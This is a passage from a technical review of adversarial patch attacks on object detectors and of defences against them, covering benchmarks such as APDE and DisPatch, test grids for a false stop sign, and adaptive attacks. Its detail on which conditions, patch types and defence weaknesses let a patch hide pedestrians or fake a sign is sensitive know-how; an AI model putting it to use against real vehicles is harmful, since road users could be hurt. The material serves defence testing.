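Athalye and colleagues included camera noise, changes in lighting and errors in printed colour in $T$ so that their attacks would still work on manufactured objects. They 3D-printed a turtle, and a classifier labelled it as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. The classifier labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 of 100. An attack that works in a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, so an attack designed for all types of weather is likely to be easier to see.

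A tester needs to know what conditions an attack was built for, and these should include at least the conditions in the test. APRICOT used EOT to optimise its patches for every rotation and for sizes from 5% to 50% of the image, but not for the slant of an oblique view. If those sizes refer to area, the patches in most of the photographs were smaller than any size they were designed for. A defence tested only on such photographs would get credit for attack failures caused by the attacker's poor preparation.

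### Rebuilding a real scene in 3D

A newer method combines the realism of photographs with a movable camera. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photograph a real place from many positions and use Gaussian splatting to build a 3D model of it from millions of small coloured blobs. They then attach a fixed patch to a surface in the model and render the scene from new viewpoints.

They compared this method with physical photographs in seven scenes. Its overall success rates agreed with the physical ones to 99.3%, compared with 93.5% for flat overlays, which warp the patch and paste it onto the image. But in close, oblique views, the overlays could predict a high success rate where the printed patch almost never worked. Testers validating a rendering method should therefore compare it with reality in each condition, because a method can match well overall and still be wrong in the views that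 matter.

Yuan and Zhang then tested patches in 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. Patches that worked in the view they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range of positions. Including changes in viewing geometry in EOT widened this range, but penalties that make a patch smoother or easier to print did little to widen it. The method covers flat patches in mostly static scenes, so it can't yet replace a simulator for tests with moving traffic.

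### A coverage grid

Because an attack's success depends heavily on the conditions, a test plan should list them in advance. The following grid suits the false stop sign specified earlier, a 60-centimetre poster beside the road.

| Condition | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 m | 5 |
| Angle from the direction of travel | 0°, 15° and 30° | 3 |
| Light | Sun, cloud and night | 3 |
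| Weather | Dry, rain and fog | 3 |
| Occlusion | None; a quarter of the poster hidden | 2 |
| Motion blur | Car at 20 km/h and at 50 km/h | 2 |

PADetBench's main grid varies neither occlusion nor motion blur, and blur is easy to underestimate. At 50 km/h, a car moves 14 centimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a poster stands 3 metres to the side, the poster's image shifts by less than one pixel from 30 metres away. The shift is about 4 pixels from 10 metres, where the poster is 60 pixels wide, and about 17 pixels from 5 metres, where it is 120 pixels wide.

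The grid has 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 540 combinations. Each needs three versions of the scene: one with the attack, one with an ordinary picture of the same size, and one with no poster. That makes 1,620 images, or 16,200 with ten repeats in different streets. At the one to two images per second that Hingun and colleagues report for REAP, software would process them in 2.25 to 4.5 hours, plus the time to build the scenes.

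If an attack fails in all ten repeats of a combination, its true success rate there could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 failures in a row. Consecutive frames of one video don't count as separate repeats, since they share the same light, print and background.

Filming the full grid is impractical. One drive towards the poster covers all five distances, which reduces the 540 combinations to 108 drives, but testing three versions with ten repeats each raises the total to 3,240. At five minutes each, those drives take 270 hours, not counting time spent waiting for fog. A tester can instead pick about a dozen combinations that include every pair of levels, such as rain with night or fog with 30°, at least once. That takes about 360 drives, or 30 hours.

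Such a selection can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine, such as rain, night and a steep angle. The tester should first run the full grid in a simulator, then add the combinations where the attack was most successful to the filming plan, along with a few where it failed. If the filmed results disagree with the simulated ones, the tester should put little trust in the simulated results for the rest of the grid.

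The report should show the success rate for each combination, not only the average. An average of 10% could mean that the attack works one time in ten in every combination, or that it works every time in 54 of the 540 combinations and never in the rest. In the second case, an attacker who knows which 54 can choose a suitable street and evening to put up the poster. Testing whether the false sign makes the car brake requires closed-loop tests, in which the car's reactions change what its camera sees next.

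## Comparing defences on the same attacks

Closed-loop tests are expensive, so most testers first compare defences on stored images and run closed-loop tests on only the best few. The comparison is fair only if every defence is tested against the same patches, on the same photographs, with the same detectors. Papers that introduce a defence tend to use their own attacks, patch sizes and placements, so their results are hard to compare. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a benchmark called APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation). Knowing what each defence is designed to detect makes the benchmark's results easier to understand.

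### What each kind of defence assumes

The most direct approach is to find the patch and paint over it before the image reaches the detector. SAC (Segment and Complete) trains a network to mark each pixel as patch or background, then expands the marked area to a complete patch shape. NAPGuard trains an object detector to draw boxes around patches, with extra steps aimed at natural-looking ones. Adyolo adds "patch" to a YOLO model as one more class. All three depend on new patches resembling those in their training data. PAD needs no training on patches. It uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that divides pictures into regions, and removes regions that don't fit their surroundings in content or spatial pattern. This can remove a noisy square on a coat, but it may also remove a large printed logo.

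Other defences rely on a property that patches are supposed to share. LGS looks for places where brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Jedi looks for high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are in a small window:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the window's pixels that have the value $k$. A blank wall has an entropy of 0, and a window in which all 256 brightness levels are equally common has an entropy of 8. LGS and Jedi assume that patches are highly detailed, but foliage and patterned dresses can be too. Z-mask assumes that patches produce unusually strong activations inside the detector, and it masks the parts of the image that do.

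Generative defences compare the image with what a model of ordinary images would produce. NutNet cuts the image into blocks and passes them through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild only ordinary images well, so NutNet masks any block that is rebuilt badly. DIFFender gives a diffusion model one prompt to locate the patch and another to restore what was behind it.

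DisPatch, which Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DisPatch*, repaints the whole image. It lays a checkerboard of 32 × 32 squares over the picture and has a diffusion model repaint the white squares using the black ones as context, then the reverse. Joining the repainted halves gives a new image $\tilde{I}$. The software measures how much each pixel has changed from the original $I$, smooths the result and sorts the pixels into two groups, those that changed a lot and those that changed little. The mask $\mathcal{A}$ marks the first group, and the detector receives

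$$\hat{I} = \mathcal{A} \odot \tilde{I} + (1-\mathcal{A}) \odot I$$

The sorting step always produces two groups, so DisPatch repaints part of the image even when there is no patch. It relies on the repainting being good enough not to affect detection. All three generative defences assume that an attack looks unlike ordinary images, and natural-looking patches are designed to break that assumption.

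Adversarial training changes the detector and leaves the image alone. It looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under the worst attack allowed in training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

To train against patches, the developer replaces the noise $\delta$ with a patch. The method assumes that future attacks will resemble those in training, as the earlier experiment with mixed attacks on YOLOv3 suggested, but the resemblance may not need to be close. *PBCAT* (2025) tested person detectors trained only on norm-bounded noise against patterned clothing designed to beat the defences. These detectors withstood the clothing better than any of the tested defences that don't use adversarial training. APDE doesn't include an adversarially trained detector, so it can't show where this approach would rank.

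### The APDE benchmark

APDE tests nine empirical defences and two certified ones, which the next section covers. Eight of its 13 attacks each supplied one patch for each of 11 detectors, and the other five supplied six patches in total, making 94. Zheng and colleagues put each patch into 1,000 photographs from the INRIA-Person and COCO test sets, producing 94,000 images. In the hiding attacks, every labelled person in a photograph carries the patch. The attacker had full access to the detector when designing these patches but took no account of the defence.

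The table shows AP for people at an IoU of 0.5. The mean covers the hiding attacks and all 11 detectors, and the minimum is the worst result for any one attack and detector. The figures without an attack come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

| Defence | No attack | Mean under attack | Minimum under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 30.7% | – |
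| NutNet | 89.4% | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | 91.4% | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 92.7% | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | 86.6% | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Adyolo | 92.7% | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | 92.7% | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | 87.9% | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Z-mask | 91.0% | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | 86.6% | 56.2% | 12.0% |

The top three defences are within a point of each other on the mean but 15 points apart on the minimum, where NutNet scores highest. The minimum is the better guide for a safety case because an attacker can pick the combination that works best.

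The 30.7% for no defence is probably not comparable with the means below it. Zheng and colleagues also report five attacks separately, and undefended AP averages 51.9% across them. Even if the other three main hiding attacks had reduced AP to zero, the average over all eight would be 32.4%, still above 30.7%. Unless the two sets of results cover different detectors, the 30.7% must come from stronger attacks than the means do. On the five separate attacks, NutNet raises AP by about 25 points on average, much less than the 46 points the table appears to show.

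The best defence overall can also perform poorly on a particular detector. On YOLOv7, AP under attack was 65.1% without a defence and averaged 63.7% with NutNet, the best defence overall. NutNet also lowered YOLOv7's clean AP from 95.6% to 87.2%. NAPGuard did best on this detector, with an AP of 77.7% under attack. Testers should therefore rerun the leading defences on the product's own detector instead of relying on the overall ranking.

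The detectors also differed in how vulnerable they were without a defence. DDETR, which uses a transformer, had the lowest undefended AP, at 4.6%. The attacker designed these patches on DDETR itself, unlike in the earlier tests of DINO.

APDE also includes an appearing attack, a patch that makes detectors report a person who isn't there. NutNet and PAD reduced AP for these false people to zero on all six detectors tested. Adyolo left it almost unchanged on YOLOv2 (35.4% to 35.1%), because its model still reported the patch as a person. PAD did much worse on the APRICOT photographs described earlier, where Ma, Aldeen and colleagues found that 33.8% of patches still caused a false detection of some kind, compared with 42.4% without a defence, 25.0% with NutNet and 24.8% with DisPatch. PAD paints the patch black, and some detectors report the black shape as an object. APDE's test counts only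 false people, so it would not count a black square that a detector reports as a suitcase.

### Finding the patch and restoring the detection

Some papers judge a defence by how accurately it locates patches. Zheng and colleagues measured this with the IoU between the defence's mask and the true patch. One version pools the pixels of all images, so large patches count for more:

$$\text{SmIoU} = \frac{\sum_n TP_n}{\sum_n (TP_n + FP_n + FN_n)}$$

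For image $n$, $TP_n$ is the number of patch pixels that the defence masks, $FP_n$ the number of other pixels it masks, and $FN_n$ the number of patch pixels it misses. A second version, NmIoU, is the average of the per-image ratios.

NAPGuard was clearly the best at locating patches, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. On AdvPatch, the overlap score was a poor guide to AP. NutNet and SAC both scored about 21% for overlap, but AP was 72.3% with NutNet and 52.4% with SAC. NAPGuard scored 65% for overlap, yet its AP was only two points higher than NutNet's.

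One reason is that two very different mistakes can get the same score. Suppose a patch covers 1,000 pixels. A defence that masks the whole patch and 3,000 pixels of background scores 1,000/4,000, or 25%. A defence that masks a quarter of the patch and nothing else scores 250/1,000, which is also 25%. The first has removed the attack, though it may have masked part of the person too, while the second has left most of the attack in place. Testers who want to know why a defence fails should report the share of the patch it masks and the share of the person it masks separately. The choice of fill for the mask matters less. Black worked somewhat better than grey in APDE, and slower methods that restore the background gave mixed results.

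### Printed patches and running times

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light and at angles from −90° to 90°. This produced 540 frames, or 18 per patch. Covering every combination would take 45 frames per patch even with only three angles, so the test can show broad trends but not how the conditions interact.

The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from 60% to 85% over the range tested. Brighter light also weakened the attacks and helped the defences. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30° of head-on, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Defences that had done well on digital images mostly did well here too. The exception was PAD, which several others overtook because it often mistook the person for a patch and masked them.

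Ma, Aldeen and colleagues ran a similar test with a printed AdvPatch 12 inches across, using 600 video frames from three settings. On YOLOv3, the patch hid the person in 80% to 100% of frames without a defence, 21% to 40% with PAD, 23% to 27% with NutNet and 17% to 26% with DisPatch. On Faster R-CNN with PAD, the patch never succeeded in more than 11% of frames, so how well PAD works against printed patches seems to depend on the detector and the scene. These success rates are high partly because the researchers counted a person as hidden unless the detector's confidence was above 0.9. A car that acts on boxes above 0.3 would have detected some of the people counted as hidden.

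Several of these defences are too slow for driving. PAD took about 30 seconds per image in APDE, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres. DisPatch took 0.32 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, during which the same car travels 4.4 metres, and Ma, Aldeen and colleagues recommend it for recorded video, not driving. SAC was the fastest defence in APDE, and NutNet was also among the fastest. Adversarial training adds no time once the detector is trained.

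### Why small gains on natural-looking patches are ambiguous

Zheng and colleagues found that most defences barely raised AP against two natural-looking attacks, GNAP, the 2021 method that searches a GAN for a picture, and DM-NAP, which uses a diffusion model. The table compares them with AdvPatch; T-SEA, which is designed to transfer between detectors; and TC-EGA, which makes repeating patterns for clothing. All figures are AP for detecting people.

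| Attack | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | DIFFender | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.9% | 52.4% | 68.4% | 74.4% | 51.6% | 72.3% |
| T-SEA | 36.6% | 48.8% | 73.6% | 79.2% | 47.6% | 68.0% |
| TC-EGA | 44.4% | 58.8% | 72.8% | 68.2% | 60.0% | 80.2% |
| GNAP | 73.5% | 73.5% | 83.2% | 81.3% | 67.5% | 80.5% |
| DM-NAP | 71.2% | 71.4% | 84.6% | 74.0% | 72.1% | 81.3% |
| No attack | 92.7% | 92.7% | 91.4% | 92.7% | 86.6% | 89.4% |

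PAD raises AP by 34.5 points against AdvPatch and by only 9.7 against GNAP. But AdvPatch had cost the detector 58.8 points and GNAP only 19.2, so no defence could have gained more than about 19 points against GNAP. It helps to calculate the share of the loss that a defence repairs:

$$R = \frac{\text{AP}_{\text{defended}} - \text{AP}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{AP}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AP}_{\text{attacked}}}$$

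PAD repairs 59% of the loss from AdvPatch, 50% from GNAP and 62% from DM-NAP. Its gains against natural-looking patches are small mostly because those patches did little damage. SAC, by contrast, repairs 31% of the loss from AdvPatch and almost none from the other two. NAPGuard repairs 69% of the loss from AdvPatch but only 40% from GNAP and 13% from DM-NAP, even though its developers designed it for natural-looking patches.

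A small gain can also be the net result of a defence undoing some of the attack's damage and adding damage of its own. DIFFender lowers AP by 6.0 points under GNAP and by 6.2 points on images with no attack, so it probably does little about the patch and loses AP through its usual side effects. NutNet lowers AP by 3.3 points on clean images, so it may undo more of GNAP's damage than its 7-point gain shows.

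Final AP has to be compared with clean AP because detectors differ in accuracy even without an attack. With NutNet, SSD and CenterNet had similar average AP under attack, at 69.2% and 71.0%, but their clean AP without a defence was 81.3% and 92.1%. SSD therefore finished about 12 points below its clean AP, and CenterNet about 21.

Natural-looking patches usually do less harm than garish ones, as measured by final AP. With every defence in the table except NAPGuard, detectors did worse against AdvPatch, T-SEA and TC-EGA than against the natural-looking GNAP and DM-NAP. A natural-looking patch may evade a defence and still do less harm than a garish patch that the defence has partly removed.

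The APDE versions of these attacks may also be weak. Zheng and colleagues used dog pictures of the kind shown in the original papers, and their DM-NAP patches left AP at 71.2%. In Yan and colleagues' tests, a DM-NAP patch made for YOLOv3 lowered that detector's AP to 28.5%. The two studies used different sets of detectors and photographs, but the gap is too wide to treat 71.2% as the lowest AP a natural-looking patch can cause. APDE also has no blank patch for comparison, so some of the 19-point loss under GNAP may come from the patch covering part of the person, and a defence that paints the patch black can't recover that part of the loss.

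*DisPatch* compared some of the same defences on the INRIA-Person test photographs, using three detectors. Its natural-looking attack is the same 2021 method as GNAP. The figures are AP averaged over the three detectors.

| Defence | No attack | AdvPatch | Natural-looking patch | AdvTexture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 55.5% | 76.6% | 73.9% |
| SAC | 92.4% | 62.0% | 76.1% | 72.2% |
| Jedi | 94.2% | 81.6% | 81.4% | 87.1% |
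| NutNet | 94.3% | 84.0% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| PAD | 93.9% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| DisPatch | 95.1% | 92.2% | 89.0% | 86.7% |

SAC again does nothing against natural-looking patches and PAD again works fairly well, which strengthens both findings. DisPatch recovers 96% of the loss from AdvPatch and 72% of the loss from the natural-looking patch. Other parts of the ranking differ from APDE's. Jedi was far behind NutNet in APDE, but here it is slightly ahead when averaged over the three attacks.

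DisPatch raises AP on clean images, although average recall, measured over several IoU thresholds, fell slightly, from 71.8% to 70.5%. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues think AP rises because the diffusion model and the detectors were trained on the same COCO photographs, so repainting makes a picture more like the detector's training data. A driving company would need a diffusion model trained on its own road scenes to expect the same benefit. If the checkerboard squares are too large, one can cover a whole small object, and the model may paint it out. Driving tests of DisPatch should therefore include distant pedestrians, who take up far less of the picture than most people in INRIA-Person.

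### High frequencies or unfamiliar data?

Zheng and colleagues argue that natural-looking patches are difficult for defences because their data distribution differs from that of the patches the defences were built to handle. Researchers have usually explained the difficulty by frequency, on the view that ordinary patches have an unusual amount of fine, sharp detail (the high-frequency part of an image), while natural-looking ones blend in. But when Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies in patches from the five attacks, they found little difference in the high frequencies between natural-looking patches and the rest.

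Their evidence for this is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ. The software runs every image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records a list of features for each. It then calculates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features in each set, and compares them:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

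Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FID is 0 when the two sets have identical statistics. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if one set has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the other has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, the FID is 9 + 1 = 10.

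The supplement gives FID scores for patches made on three detectors:

| Sets compared | DDETR | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch and T-SEA | 61 | 57 | 63 |
| AdvPatch and TC-EGA | 77 | 68 | 142 |
| AdvPatch and GNAP | 120 | 149 | 97 |
| AdvPatch and DM-NAP | 108 | 152 | 196 |
| GNAP and DM-NAP | 99 | 138 | 185 |
| Clean images and AdvPatch | 102 | 91 | 101 |
| Clean images and GNAP | 112 | 159 | 100 |
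| Clean images and DM-NAP | 108 | 156 | 198 |

For defences that learn from examples of patches, the scores fit the argument well. On DDETR and Faster R-CNN, the patches from AdvPatch, T-SEA and TC-EGA resemble one another, while those from GNAP and DM-NAP are far from all three. A network trained on noisy patches would have had no examples similar to the last two. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), which introduced DM-NAP, had already suggested this as the reason SAC failed against its patches. TC-EGA's patch for YOLOv2 is an exception that also supports the argument. It doesn't look natural, but it is far from the other patches, and AP with NAPGuard was only 47.5% against it, compared with 72.9% against T-SEA.

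The FID scores match the results for generative defences less well. NutNet and DIFFender look for departures from ordinary images, so distance from clean images should matter for them. On Faster R-CNN, the natural-looking patches are farther from clean images than AdvPatch is, which should make them easier to find. FID also compares distributions of images, but each attack supplied only one patch per detector (the GNAP patch for Faster R-CNN is a picture of a dog), which limits what the scores can show.

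The case against frequency is weaker than the case for unfamiliar data. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) splits images into six levels of detail with a wavelet transform, which records how strong each level is at each place. AdvPatch and AdvTexture patterns were much stronger than ordinary image patches at the five finest levels. Zheng and colleagues compared one kind of attack with another, so the two findings are compatible. Together, they imply that a defence based on fine detail should catch natural-looking patches as easily as noisy ones. The supplement includes tests of LGS, Jedi and Z-mask on dog-shaped and cartoon-patterned patches. With these defences, AP was 64–72% against such patches and 63–73% against T-SEA's square ones. But no undefended AP is given beside these figures, so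 they don't show how much AP each defence recovered.

The *DisPatch* comparison tests Jedi more clearly because it includes undefended AP. Jedi repaired 68% of the loss from AdvPatch but only 28% from the natural-looking patch. This suggests that natural-looking patches are less busy in a way that affects Jedi, although entropy is not the same as frequency. Unfamiliar data is therefore a good explanation for failures of SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard, while simple image statistics may still explain some failures of the other defences.

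### Retraining on more kinds of patch

If defences fail because the patches are unfamiliar, training them on more patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on 60% of APDE and tested them on the rest. They kept AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, two attacks that put patterns on clothing, out of the training data. The table gives AP before and after retraining.

| Attack | SAC | Adyolo | NAPGuard |
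|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 51.8% → 71.6% | 66.6% → 72.5% | 83.6% → 86.3% |
| TC-EGA | 58.2% → 71.4% | 63.5% → 70.9% | 68.5% → 85.3% |
| AdvPatch | 56.5% → 73.3% | 65.5% → 72.1% | 78.5% → 85.1% |
| GNAP | 70.0% → 76.9% | 72.9% → 78.5% | 79.0% → 85.4% |
| DM-NAP | 68.5% → 76.5% | 69.3% → 76.8% | 71.4% → 85.7% |
| AdvCloak (unseen) | 4.2% → 71.3% | 18.3% → 22.4% | 52.2% → 73.2% |
| AdvTshirt (unseen) | 34.3% → 64.5% | 8.2% → 37.5% | 50.2% → 70.9% |

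NAPGuard's results are the best evidence for the argument. After retraining, its AP is between 85% and 87% on all five familiar attacks, and it is no longer weak against DM-NAP and TC-EGA. SAC's results are harder to interpret because it improved more against noisy patches than against natural-looking ones.

The paper's headline gain of 15.1 points is the average of all 21 changes. SAC's jump of 67 points on AdvCloak accounts for more than a fifth of the total. The average gain is 9.6 points on the five attacks in the training data and 28.7 on the two unseen ones. All three defences had started lower on the unseen attacks than on any of the familiar ones, which left more room to improve, so the larger gain does not show that retraining works better on unseen attacks. Adyolo still ends with an AP of 22% on AdvCloak. Both unseen attacks also come from the same broad family as attacks in the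 training data. Neither is natural-looking, so the experiment does not show how a retrained defence would handle a new kind of natural-looking patch, such as those from Diff-NAT.

The choice of training data made a large difference. Retraining SAC on GAP, an older set of 9,266 images, raised its AP on AdvTshirt to 45.1%, compared with 64.5% for APDE. Retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT's roughly 1,000 photographs lowered its AP on AdvCloak from 52.2% to 43.9%. APDE is both larger and more varied than the other two sets, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and variety.

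Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured more directly how much accuracy falls on unfamiliar patches. They trained simple classifiers on one patch design at a time to tell whether an image contained a patch. On new images with the same patch, their best combination was right about 99% of the time. On nine other patches, the best average was 77% to 80%, and it came from a different combination. A tester who picks a patch finder by its score on familiar patches may therefore miss the one that works best on unfamiliar patches. Test results should always list which patch designs the defence had already seen.

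### Moving the comparison to the road

APDE and the main *DisPatch* tests use photographs in which people are often large and close. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* tested two leading defences, NAPGuard and PAD, on driving images. NAPGuard's AP for finding patches fell from 99.5% on INRIA-Person to between 43% and 58% on driving datasets, and PAD often missed the patches. Patch finding predicts recovery poorly, so these results don't establish how many pedestrians the detector would miss, but they are a reason not to assume that INRIA-Person scores hold on the road.

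Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared image filters, adversarial training and a diffusion model called DiffPIR on two driving tasks, one of which was finding stop signs with YOLOv8. Under RP2, the only sticker attack in the stop-sign task, AP was 89.0% with no defence, 89.5% with a median filter, 93.7% with DiffPIR and 82.0% after adversarial training on a mixture of attacks. But DiffPIR takes one to two seconds per image, while the filters take about 20 milliseconds. Adversarial training used only 416 images, which may be why it did worse than no defence.

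In the same test, Auto-PGD left AP at 95.1%, while random noise lowered it to 70.5%, even though Auto-PGD is normally much stronger than random noise. When a strong attack does less harm than noise, it most likely doesn't suit the task or isn't working properly, so a high AP under that attack isn't evidence that a defence works.

The second task was estimating the distance to the car ahead. For cars within 20 metres, Auto-PGD caused an average error of 34.5 metres. Adversarial training reduced this to 5.8 metres and DiffPIR to 5.0. However, when the images contained random noise, the adversarially trained model was wrong by an average of 43 metres for cars 60 to 80 metres away, compared with 0.14 metres without the defence. A tester who checked only the dangerous close range would have missed this. The errors are signed averages, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so a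 report should also give the average absolute error.

### Patches in noisy images

Real cameras add noise, especially in poor light, and most comparisons of defences leave it out. Kumar and Agarwal put patches and noise into the same images. Their patches came from attacks on image classifiers, so the patches alone lowered mAP on COCO by only 3 to 4 points for Faster R-CNN and four recent YOLO models. Patches and noise together lowered mAP by 16 to 21 points from its level on clean images.

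Kumar and Agarwal conclude that combining a patch with noise makes a much stronger attack on detectors. Their results can't establish this because they did not test noise alone. YOLOv8 scored 36.7 on clean images, 33.4 with a patch and 15.9 with both. If noise alone would have lowered the score to about 19.2, the two effects are merely additive. Only a score above 19.2 with noise alone would show that the patch and noise strengthen each other's effect.

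The evidence from classifiers is better. On ResNet-50, the attack's success rate rose from 7% to about 30% when the researchers added noise. This rate appears to count only images given the attacker's chosen label, since it is far below the rate of wrong answers for some other models. Random noise would rarely produce that label, so the noise probably helped the patch.

Noise also affects the defence. Kumar and Agarwal's best method for spotting unfamiliar patches lost another 5 to 6 percentage points of accuracy on noisy images, and adding random noise to its training images didn't help. A tester can measure these effects by running four versions of each image (clean, noise only, patch only, and both) with the defence on and off.

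## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Zheng and colleagues made the APDE patches to fool undefended detectors. NutNet's average AP of 76.5% therefore shows how it copes with attackers who don't know it is there. An attacker who does know can keep searching for a patch that beats both the detector and NutNet. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the stored set of attacks and $\mathcal{T}$ is every attack that the threat model allows, then

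$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{T}} \text{AP}(a)\;\le\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{S}} \text{AP}(a)$$

because $\mathcal{T}$ includes all the stored attacks. A fixed set of attacks gives only an upper limit on robustness. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can lower that limit, although no number of failed attacks proves that the next one will fail too.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) say in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an adaptive attack must be designed after the developers have fixed every detail of the defence. If the developers then change the defence, the tester needs a new attack. They also suggest running many attacks and scoring each image by the one that works best on it. Suppose one sticker hides 50 of 100 pedestrians from the detector and another hides the other 50. Each sticker has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who picks the right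 one for each pedestrian succeeds every time. On a road, the attacker can choose a sticker for the site but not for each video frame, so a tester should score each scene by the attack that works best across the whole scene.

### Putting the defence inside the objective

For a hiding attack, the adaptive attacker's goal has this general form:

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{N}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,A,z}\Big[\,s\big(f_z(D_z(x_{\text{adv}}))\big)+\lambda\, r(x_{\text{adv}})\Big]$$

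Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the photograph with the patch $P$ in place, $D$ is whatever the defence does to the image, $f$ is the detector and $s$ is its confidence in the object. The letter $z$ stands for any random choices the defence makes. Some defences also compute a score $r$ for how suspicious the image looks, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the attacker tries to keep that score low. The set $\mathcal{N}$ contains the patches the specification allows, such as natural-looking ones. An attacker who ignores the defence leaves out $D$, $r$ and $z$.

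Writing the objective down is much easier than solving it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated. A reviewer who reads that a defence "withstands adaptive attacks" should ask who built the attacks and what they tried.

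### When gradients mislead

A white-box search relies on gradients, which measure how the detector's score changes when each pixel changes slightly. A defence can make the gradients useless without removing any of the detector's errors. Suppose it rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives the search no direction to follow. Patches that fool the detector still exist, and an attacker can often find them by using a smooth approximation of the rounding step to guide the search.

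Gradients can also mislead when the defence is random, because each measurement points in a different direction, or when a long chain of calculations makes them shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on one of these effects, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one partially.

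One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept accuracy at 80% under its developers' own white-box attack. A better attack cut this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. There was already a sign of the problem in the developers' results, where attacks made on a different model and carried over had lowered accuracy to 67%, even though the white-box attack should have been stronger.

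That is one of five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. A reviewer can look for them in a table of results without running any code.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can |
| A larger budget (a bigger patch or more noise) doesn't raise the success rate | Every change that fits the small budget also fits the large one |
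| Random search succeeds where gradients fail | Useful gradients should lead to errors that guesswork can find |
| A one-step attack beats one with many steps | Extra steps should improve the attack |
| An attack with no limit sometimes fails | An attacker who can repaint the whole frame can replace it with an empty road |

Each of the five signs points to a faulty attack, so a robustness figure reported with one is little evidence that the defence works. In the stop-sign test by Chen and colleagues, for example, random noise did more harm than Auto-PGD. Results that show none of the signs are weaker evidence that the attack is sound, because gradients can be misleading without producing any of them.

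### Which APDE defences held up

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on the nine empirical defences in APDE. They repeated the adaptive attacks that developers had published for five of the defences and designed their own for the other four, as their supplement explains.

| Defence | What the adaptive attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | Repeated the developers' attack | Easily bypassed |
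| Adyolo, NAPGuard | Included the defence's own output in the objective | Vulnerable |
| PAD | Made the patch match its surroundings | Largely held |
| LGS | Made the patch smoother | Fairly easily bypassed |
| NutNet | Repeated the developers' attack | More affected than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | Repeated the developers' attack | Less affected than NutNet |
| Z-mask, Jedi | Repeated the developers' attacks | Adaptive attacks gained little |

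Zheng and colleagues explain these results by arguing that a patch without the high entropy that Jedi detects, or the strong activations that Z-mask detects, is a weaker attack, which offsets what the attacker gains by evading the defence. If they are right, the protection comes from the patches themselves, and a better method of searching for patches won't remove it. But Jedi and Z-mask were among the weakest defences against the ordinary APDE patches, so an attacker has little need to adapt to them.

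PAD's result has a different explanation. Zheng and colleagues could not trace gradients through PAD's pipeline, which relies on Segment Anything, so they used an indirect attack that pushed the patch to resemble its surroundings in content and pattern. They attribute PAD's success to the difficulty of optimising against it, a difficulty that misleading gradients would also produce. Segment Anything is a neural network, so the obstacle is probably in the steps around it, such as deciding which regions to remove. Attackers have found substitutes for steps like that before.

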